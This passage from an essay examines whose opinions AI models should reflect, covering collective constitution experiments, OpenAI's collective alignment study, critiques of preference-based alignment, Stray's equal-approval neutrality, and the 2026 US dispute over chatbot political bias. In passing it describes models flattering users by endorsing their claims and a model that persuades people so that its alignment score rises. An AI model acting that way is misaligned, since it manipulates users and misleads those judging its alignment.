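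Two developers have tried versions of this. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the first in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software found two groups with different voting patterns, and the team kept principles that had support in both.

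The resulting constitution shared about half of its concepts and values with the one Anthropic had written, and emphasized objectivity and impartiality more. The team then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a test covering nine characteristics, such as age and disability, and did equally well on language and mathematics. On OpinionQA, the two models expressed similar political opinions.

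In this case, changing who wrote the principles did little to change whose opinions the model matched. That isn't surprising, because principles that both groups support are unlikely to favour one side of a political question. The method also leaves out whatever divides the groups, so a developer can learn from it that people want impartiality, but not what to do when they disagree about what is impartial. As Halpern and colleagues point out, a constitution is also a product of combining people's preferences, so the problems of combining them arise again when the constitution is written.

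OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked people to judge answers instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal behaviour is debatable. They ranked four answers to each prompt, three of which OpenAI had generated to cover a range of realistic opinions. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, then ranked the same answers by how well they fitted OpenAI's Model Spec.

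People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement doesn't show that people endorse the Spec. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings might have matched participants' nearly as often without the Spec. Having it rank the answers with no Spec, or with a deliberately different one, would show how much the Spec contributed. Agreement was also weaker on political content, which is the most important result here and is hidden by the average.

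OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec that would bring it closer to the participants' views. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. In the review, it considered risks that people judging one prompt at a time had little reason to think about, such as large-scale political persuasion. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they meant, and said it was less likely to adopt changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules.

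In Coyne's terms, OpenAI's participants provided evidence but had no authority, because the company remained free to disagree with them. That may be sensible for a first experiment with a self-selected group who could all read English. But a company that consults the public this way shouldn't say that the public decided.

### The user, and the people most affected

Another possibility is to let each user decide, rather than any group. Someone who wants help with a speech already knows which side they are on, and a model that refuses because most of the country disagrees isn't very useful. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2023 that the company would make ChatGPT's default version as neutral as possible. But Altman saw personalisation as the real solution, because people disagree about what neutral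 means. The 2026 Spec also explains how a model should use memories and earlier conversations to work out what a user wants.

Serving users' purposes doesn't require sharing their opinions, though, and a model that tries to share them can easily become sycophantic. Users may not want a model to share their opinions anyway. In a study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, 10,000 Americans judged whether AI answers were politically slanted. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their party. But asking about slant may have made people value neutrality more than they would in ordinary use. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who just picked the better answer, tended to choose the one that endorsed their claim.

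A model also affects people who don't use it. If a landlord asks it for an advertisement that puts off tenants of a certain religion, those tenants have the most at stake but never see the conversation.

This is one reason to give extra weight to the community most affected. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular situation often know things about it that outsiders miss. A blind voter may see at once that an answer about polling stations is useless or humiliating. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about ten of its members, and perhaps none of them would judge that answer. To find harms, a developer therefore needs varied raters more than proportionally sampled ones.

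It is less clear that affected people should have the final say. Their experience is good evidence about harm, but compulsory voting affects nearly everyone in some way, and blind voters presumably disagree with each other about it. Somebody also has to decide which groups count. Coyne describes jury learning, a method from 2022 that predicts how individual raters would judge an answer. The developer still chooses which people make up the jury, and in what proportions, but the method makes that choice visible.

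### Whether preferences are the right target

All of these proposals assume that the developer should satisfy somebody's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that assumption, which they call preferentism. They criticize it both as a description of people and as a goal for AI.

Training a reward model assumes that people choose what they value most, with some random noise. Real errors are often systematic, and choices alone can't reveal them. Someone who always mistakenly picks the answer they value less produces the same data as someone with the opposite preferences. To tell them apart, a developer needs assumptions about how people make mistakes, and those assumptions don't come from the data.

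A single score also can't represent values that a person is unable to compare. Suppose a rater thinks answer A is better for democracy and answer B is better for liberty, and can't say which matters more. A reward model would give A and B about the same score, as if they were equally good. If they were, a slightly better-written version of A should beat B. But the rater might still be unable to choose, because better writing doesn't settle how democracy compares with liberty.

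If the goal is to satisfy preferences, a developer has no grounds for rejecting any of them. A person's preferences can be consistent and still include wanting their neighbours mistreated. Preferences also change, and a model can cause the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means satisfying the preferences people express, we can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. Suppose 60% of the population supports compulsory voting and a model always argues for it. If the model persuades half of the opponents, 80% will agree with it, and its score for matching users' stances will rise by 20 points even though its answers haven't changed.

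Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards that suit its role and that its stakeholders negotiate. A speechwriting tool should argue for whichever side its user is on. An assistant on an electoral commission's website should explain the law to the same user without trying to change the user's opinion. Neither task requires knowing how opinion is divided in the population. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore expect many systems with different standards, instead of one system aligned with all of humanity.

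People disagree about standards too, so the question of whose opinions count remains. The proposal helps only if people who disagree about an issue can more easily agree on how a model should handle it. There is some evidence that they can. Both of Anthropic's voter groups supported principles of impartiality, and OpenAI's participants largely agreed with its model's rankings on honesty and fairness. But OpenAI's results also suggest that people agree less when the content is political, which is where these standards would be needed most.

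### Whether matching opinions is enough

Some researchers treat a difference of opinion as a failure of alignment. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, report "a concerning misalignment of values between ChatGPT and the average American". Their concern is reasonable if ChatGPT pushes millions of people towards opinions that most of them reject, but holding average opinions wouldn't necessarily make ChatGPT aligned.

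Santurkar and colleagues warned that matching a group's opinions also means matching its prejudices. If 70% of a town's residents would refuse to rent to a religious minority, a model with the same opinion distribution would get a perfect score, even if it helped a landlord write an advertisement excluding that minority. An alternative is to match what residents would think after hearing from the people they want to exclude. That may be a better target, but an ordinary survey doesn't measure it, and whoever chose which reasons residents heard would influence the result.

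A model should not match people's opinions when those opinions are common misconceptions. Developers could restrict matching to questions of value, but many political questions are partly factual. For example, people disagree about compulsory voting partly because they expect different effects on turnout, and some of them must be wrong.

A model's survey answers also don't guarantee how it will behave. Röttger and colleagues found models that agreed with a statement in a questionnaire and then argued against it in an essay. We have even less reason to expect survey answers to predict what a model does when it can send emails or edit files. A model could match public opinion on privacy exactly and still forward a user's medical records to the wrong person, and OpinionQA would not detect the problem.

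### Whether matching is necessary

A model that explains both sides of compulsory voting and declines to choose has no stance to compare with anyone's. If a researcher forces it to choose and it picks at random, its 50–50 split scores 0.90 against a population that splits 60–40. A model that argues passionately for compulsory voting in half of its conversations and against it in the other half would get the same score. Most people would probably trust the first model more, so their trust must depend on something other than how closely a model's answers match the population's.

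A poor match doesn't always indicate a fault, either. Some populations agree almost unanimously on questions that divide the rest of the world, and a model that presents both sides will match those populations badly.

Matching people's opinions matters more in two situations. The first is when nearly everyone shares a value. A model that disagreed that torturing people for fun is wrong would be badly misaligned. Agreement on such values is a useful check, though we want the model to oppose torture because it is wrong, not because most people in a survey said so. The second is when a model has to act. A model that moderates a forum must either remove a post or leave it up, so it can't just describe both sides. It has to apply somebody's standard of what is offensive, and the community's own is a reasonable choice.

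### Answers that both sides call fair

For conversations about contested questions, the main alternative to matching people's opinions is even-handedness, which is hard to define. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) starts by rejecting two definitions. The first requires every statement to be true, but a model can still mislead people by selecting which true facts to present. The second is worse. It requires the model to leave people's opinions unchanged, so the model would have to hide good arguments from anyone they might persuade.

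Stray discusses an experiment from early 2024 in which people talked about politics with several language models. People of all political orientations became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. Stray doesn't think this shift alone proves bias. The shift might be acceptable if the models gave good reasons, but not if they left out important information.

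Stray proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. A developer asks people on each side of an issue whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. The best answer gets the same approval rate on every side, and that rate is as high as possible. The table gives invented results for five answers about compulsory voting, which 60% of the public supports.

| Answer | Supporters who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair | Whole public |
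|---|---|---|---|
| Argues only in favour | 98% | 4% | 60% |
| Gives both sides, mostly in favour | 95% | 65% | 83% |
| Gives both sides, slightly more in favour | 85% | 78% | 82% |
| Gives both sides equally | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Refuses to discuss it | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A developer who maximised approval among the whole public would choose the answer mostly in favour, because supporters outnumber opponents. One who used equal approval would ignore the size of each side and choose the balanced answer, which has 75% approval. Equal approval also rules out refusing, because a refusal treats both sides alike but satisfies few people on either.

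The table also shows that the aim is ambiguous. More people on both sides approve of the answer that is slightly more in favour, but strict equality excludes it. Stray elsewhere describes the aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which would favour this answer, because at least 78% of each side approves of it. The second definition seems preferable, since nobody gains from lower approval.

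Under either version, the side that is hardest to please has the most influence. Opponents could call fair answers unfair until the model gave them more space, much as raters can manipulate Borda count. Sincere false beliefs cause a similar problem. People who believe that vaccines cause autism may call any answer that corrects them unfair, so a model could win their approval only by leaving the correction out. Somebody also has to decide which views count as sides. Stray offers the rule as a default for when nobody has more specific knowledge, and says it won't always give an ideal answer.

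Equal approval still depends on raters, but they judge whether an answer represents them rather than whether it matches their opinion. A model can't share the opinions of both supporters and opponents of compulsory voting, but both groups can truthfully say that the same answer represents them.

### The political dispute

In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order described such models as "neutral, nonpartisan tools", but it also named diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as an example of ideological dogma, so its idea of neutrality reflected one side of a political argument. According to Schaul, Democrats feared that AI would start tilting to the right.

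The order barred developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments in a model's answers, unless the user had asked for such judgments or could readily see them. Intent is hard to establish because some of the left lean in language models probably comes from pretraining text. A developer could comply by adding no partisan judgments and still sell a model that leans left.

Schaul tested six models for the Washington Post in June 2026, using questions from the Dartmouth and Stanford study. The models had to answer in no more than 30 words, and Schaul judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

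- OpenAI's GPT-5.5: 80%
- DeepSeek V4 Pro: 70%
- Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab: 50%
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8: 43%
- Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company: 40%
- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro: 7%

The percentages are consistent with 30 questions, in which case Claude and Grok differ by one answer. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test does not resemble ordinary use, where Claude has more room for context. A 30-word limit makes it harder to present two sides, but Gemini did so in 93% of its answers, so the limit can't explain everything. Schaul also asked each question five times and found the results fairly stable.

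The test measures whether an answer includes both sides, not whether either side would call it fair. It also shows how easily people confuse neutrality with matching public opinion. Schaul notes that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, although most Americans have long supported it. Matching the majority would mean arguing for the death penalty, which would be just as one-sided.

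Ceren Budak, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that neutrality is only one of the values people care about, and worries more about harm to vulnerable groups. Other scholars argue that a middle position is still a position and tends to help the stronger side. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for resources, which some readers will think takes balance too far. The Decoder adds that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

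Vice President JD Vance criticized AI developers in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026. He said that the people behind almost all powerful AI models, perhaps excluding Musk, are very secular and very progressive, according to Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). He said they would build their worldview into every answer unless they were accountable to the American people. As an example, he said that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama* reports that news outlets repeated this example without further detail, and that Vance wanted Congress to pass free-speech protections for the age of AI.

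Parker Molloy replied in the New Republic four days later with *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (2026), whose summary describes Musk as the one developer "who's been caught doing it". The Decoder's account of the Post's test had already noted that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights that matched Musk's public stance, which suggested that somebody had intervened on that topic. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

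The Post's results support Vance's claim that most models lean left, but not the explanation that they reflect their creators' politics. Gab says it built Arya on conservative principles, and Musk promotes Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, yet both models gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Gemini's answers suggest that developers can still change a model's lean when they try, so a company that knows about a lean and leaves it in place has some responsibility for it.

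Vance also asked whom these machines answer to, and that is a reasonable question whatever caused the lean. Under a law, they would answer partly to Congress, which would then have to define what counts as a fair answer from a chatbot. Officials could use that power to favour their own side. Brookings warns that pressuring companies to make chatbots more conservative to please the administration would also undermine trust in them.
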